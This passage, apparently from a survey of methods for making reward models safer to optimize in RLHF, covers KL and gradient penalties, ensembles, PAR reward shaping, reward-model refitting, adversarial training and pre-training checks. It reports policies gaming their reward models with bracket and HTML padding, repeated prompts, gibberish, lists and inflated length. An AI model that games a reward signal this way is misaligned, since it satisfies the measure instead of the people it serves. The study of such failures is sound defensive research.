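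When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, but the policies trained on these ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties within a group, so GRPO had more differences to learn from, as the work on reward variance would suggest. But many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and the accuracy measure gave partial credit only to ratings.

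The study doesn't show whether the best judge for selection is also the best for training, because Zhang and colleagues didn't use the best-of-N scoring format in training. In that format, the judge gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 100.

Such comparisons are rare partly because training runs are expensive. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces them with best-of-eight tournaments, in which a judge repeatedly chooses between two answers. The paper's new judge beat a GRPO-trained judge by 7.6 percentage points in the quality of the winning answers. The tournament tests the comparisons that would guide the first training updates, but it can't show how the judge would handle the answers those updates would make more common.

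## Ways to make a reward model safer to optimize

A developer with an imperfect reward model can constrain the policy, use the scores more cautiously, update the reward model as the policy changes, or train it beforehand on answers that optimization is likely to find. Most of these methods delay reward hacking but don't rule it out, and several have no effect on best-of-N.

### KL penalties and early stopping

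A KL penalty is the usual way to restrain optimization, and it can prevent a real loss of quality. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting policy's. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score the reward model gave the policy but raised the policy's win rate.

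The penalty may not do anything that stopping training earlier wouldn't. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, a stronger penalty did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, give a formula that helps explain the similarity. It describes how a feature of the policy's answers, such as the number of headers, responds when a new reward model starts to reward it more. After training time $t$, the change in the feature is proportional to

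$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta},$$

where $\eta$ is the speed of learning. Early in training this is close to $\eta t$, which doesn't depend on $\beta$. When $\eta\beta t$ reaches 0.1, the penalty has reduced the change by only about 5%. The change levels off much later, at a limit proportional to $1/\beta$. In the researchers' runs, the early response didn't depend on $\beta$, and the later response leveled off at about half the predicted limit, as if training had an extra brake of its own. In a short run, the number of steps therefore limits the policy more than $\beta$ does.

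Early stopping also saves compute, but deciding when to stop requires a measure of quality other than the reward model. A chi-squared penalty has better worst-case guarantees than a KL penalty, but the two performed about equally well in Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient:

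$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average score and $\gamma$ sets the strength. They reason that true quality changes gradually between similar answers, so a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. Near such a peak, small changes to the policy's weights change the average score a lot. The method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one setup this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

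The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, using either a rule or a small language model to grade the answers. The language model could see the known answer. The table gives test accuracy:

| Penalty | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
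| KL | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but it lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points under rule-based grading. On AlpacaFarm, a set of chat prompts, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons, versus 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

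The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, but text has no natural distance between answers. The researchers also warn that the method might favor score peaks that are flat but wrong. This could happen in the earlier example with a one-in-a-million exploit, where the largest entry in the gradient of the average score is 0.25 for the base policy, about 2.3 when the exploit makes up 54% of answers, and about 0.08 when it makes up 99%. A gradient penalty would discourage the takeover but barely penalize the policy once the exploit dominated. A sudden rise in the gradient may still be a useful alarm, since the gradient grew as judge hacking began in the unpenalized GSM8K runs.

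A simpler variant keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets its reference to the current policy. In theory this should be dangerous, because if every round reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/i$. In the exploit example, one round at $\beta = 1$ leaves the exploit at 1.2% of answers, and a second raises it to 99.1%. In practice, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed $\beta$ did as well. They didn't improve Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. Resets also need many more training steps.

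### Ensembles of reward models

An early defense was to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

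Suppose the five models score one answer 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, but the second scores higher under the minimum and under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, which lowers the first answer's score to 0.52. If all five models wrongly score the first answer 5, however, it scores higher under all three rules.

For best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when they averaged the ensemble's scores, but not when they used either of the two cautious rules. In PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced the decline, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of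 0.2 to prevent the decline and lost a good deal of performance.

Later work with human preference data was less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. They also had to fix the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, because otherwise a minimum or median might reflect only differences in that constant between models.

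On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with the mean of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy 90% of the time. Five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and a single model averaged 85.3%. Separate pretraining also helped most in PPO, but it takes by far the most compute of any way to build an ensemble, and it didn't eliminate reward hacking. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, lists made up about half of the policy's answers. In another task, summaries doubled in length, and in a third, which rewarded factual consistency, the policy increasingly left out numbers.

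The arithmetic of averaging shows why more models can't fix this. If each model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models still leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. The models' disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also separates shared from unshared errors, and adds that an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt doesn't affect which answer is selected. Errors that the models share but that vary with the answer can still be exploited.

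*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K, using several evaluators made the reward curve smoother than using a single evaluator. Accuracy still collapsed late in training while the combined reward kept rising.

Subtracting the disagreement between reward models from the reward can also add noise. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that differed only in their random seed. Their disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers designed to exploit one of the models. A disagreement penalty is therefore most useful once the policy has started writing unusual answers.

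### Bounded rewards

Another cautious approach limits how much an extreme score can earn. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer from the starting policy and pass the difference through the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

In Preference as Reward (PAR), the reward is the reward model's estimated probability that the new answer beats a reference answer, computed by applying a sigmoid to the difference between their scores. PAR doesn't help a reranker, because the sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order.

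In the exploit example, the plain, good and exploit answers score 0, 1 and 10. With the plain answer as the reference, their shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and just under 1. The exploit's lead over the good answer shrinks from 9 points to 0.27, while the good answer's lead over the plain one shrinks only from 1 point to 0.23. At $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal policy gives the good answer 99.5% of the time and the exploit 0.2%. Its true reward is 0.99, whereas optimizing the unshaped scores reaches at most 0.71. If $\beta$ is low enough, the optimal policy still mostly gives the exploit.

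Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other remedies after one epoch of PPO on Gemma 2 2B. With unshaped scores, the policy's length-controlled win rate against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1%. The win rate was 70.8% with PAR, 67.0% with rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far, and 60.7% with averaging the weights of five reward models. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, perhaps because the limit could rise along with the scores.

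These figures compare the policies at the end of each run, when several had already collapsed. PAR made much less difference to the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes the exact stopping point less important. The researchers suggest stopping when the shaped reward levels off, which requires no outside judge. However, a plateau shows only that the reward model assigns a probability near 1 to the new answers being better, and it could do the same for answers that exploit its errors.

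PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic, the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. They explain that very large scores make a critic's predictions unstable. With Qwen3 4B, PPO didn't collapse even without shaping. Clip and Delta apply a similar limit to step-by-step scores. Fang and colleagues use anchor labels to fix the scale of the scores when the reward model is trained.

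### Reward models that follow the policy

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons instead. They weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is to write its two answers than the original policy was:

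$$w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

With enough data, training on the weighted pairs is equivalent to training on labeled pairs from the current policy. A reward model too simple to be accurate everywhere then becomes as accurate as it can be on the responses that policy produces.

Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples raised Pythia 1B's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, with a gold reward model as the judge. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. Neither result required new labels.

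The weights probably don't explain most of the improvement. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times as likely then gets only about 1.1 times the weight. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain, which fits the later results on reference resets. Old pairs also can't be used to learn how people would judge kinds of answers that the original policy never wrote.

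PARED, the method from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, can refit its reward model with little compute and no preference labels. The reward model is a logistic regression trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers. It uses eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

When this reward model reranked 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, its top choice beat a random candidate in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. For training, the researchers started with Qwen 2.5 3B fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations, which already beat the original model 79.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that win rate to 85.8% when they refitted the reward model, but lowered it to 58.1% when they kept the reward model frozen. The reranking result isn't comparable with the training results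 because the reranking test used a different policy and opponent.

The frozen reward model favored long answers. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532, and the reward model eventually scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations. With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving 83.7% with a frozen reward model and 84.6% with refitting. Refitting mattered most when the reward model contained a feature that the policy could easily exploit.

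PARED's signal weakens as the policy comes to resemble the demonstrations. The method also isn't always the best way to use its features. With Gemma 3 4B, training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings gave a 75.9% win rate, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

### Training on exploits and on the best answers

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy does. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to attack the reward model. The attacker earns

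$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)$$

when the target model's score $r_1$ is above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, and less otherwise. The score $r_2$ comes from a second reward model, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1, so the attacker looks for answers that only the target overrates. The researchers keep the attacks with unusually large gaps and add about 1,000 pairs to the training data, with an ordinary answer as the preferred one. They then train a new reward model and repeat the process once.

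The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, and human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on it. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave high scores to answers with gibberish in the middle (83% confirmed), and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to answers without punctuation (79% confirmed).

The policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the adversarially trained reward model as with an ordinary one. In the gold-model experiment, the policy's best performance was only slightly higher. The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark reflected almost none of the added robustness. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse.

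The attacker can't find flaws that both reward models share. It also stopped succeeding after two rounds, which is evidence of robustness against that attacker but not against every policy. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, where a few candidates should rarely include such strange answers.

Removing exploits doesn't teach a reward model to distinguish good answers from great ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tries to make rubrics capture this difference by comparing strong answers and adding criteria that separate them. Comparing great answers led to finer criteria more often than comparing good ones, which often led to basic corrections such as penalties for obvious mistakes. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required a statement that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

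A rubric with more detailed criteria can still be one-sided. In rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training raised the share of criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria about what to include, while the share for criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

### Testing a reranker before training on it

Suppose a reward model chooses well among 16 answers, and a developer wants to train the same policy against it. A sample of 16 answers to each of 200 prompts is enough for the first four of these checks:

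1. Have an independent judge compare pairs of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and measure how often the reward model agrees.
2. Repeat the test with pairs of one top answer and one middling answer, as ranked by the independent judge. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 52% is indistinguishable from guessing.
3. Put the scores on a common scale and measure their variance within each prompt. If it is very low, use a different reward model or normalization, or expect slow training.
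4. Calculate how the scores vary with features such as length, and with the independent judge's scores. For example, suppose four answers contain 12, 4, 0 and 0 list items, and a new reward model changes their scores by +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The covariance is +0.6, so switching to the new model should lead to more lists.
5. Score deliberately bad answers, including empty ones, repeated prompts, gibberish, padding and confident claims to be correct. If the reward model rejects all 300 examples of one kind, it probably accepts fewer than 1% of them.
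6. Train briefly with the intended algorithm and settings, and have the independent judge score the policy at regular intervals.

The first two checks are based on experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which both kinds of pairs predicted PPO results moderately well. The evidence for reward variance is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that it predicted early progress much less well in their replications than in their main experiment, and high variance is not evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize.

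The covariance check has the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, then forecast the results of 54 training runs before starting them. They excluded two of the eight altered models because many answers reached the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which they agreed across six starting policies, and explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. For three real reward model upgrades, the forecasts explained 66%.

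The same method's forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. It ranked the altered reward models almost perfectly by how far their scores would diverge from true reward over the first 30 steps (a correlation of 0.94). By step 200, that ranking had reversed, although the real upgrades kept their order. The covariance identity allows for these reversals, so a developer should repeat the calculation during training. The study tested changes from one reward model to another, so the method's accuracy for a completely new reward model is unknown.

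Exploit probes have a more limited record. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate is a much better predictor of which flaw a policy will exploit when combined with how often the policy writes that kind of answer. Failing a probe is a good reason to fix the reward model, but passing one gives no information about exploits the developer didn't think of.

The trial run is the only check that includes answers produced during training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that score similarly on three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily with both. Only periodic outside tests, which covered general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, showed that the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

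A trial can still end too early, as the reversal between steps 30 and 200 shows, so it should move the policy about as far as the full run will. The judge also needs to be independent of the reward model, including in its training data. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their PPO policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data, they detected less reward hacking than when they used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data.
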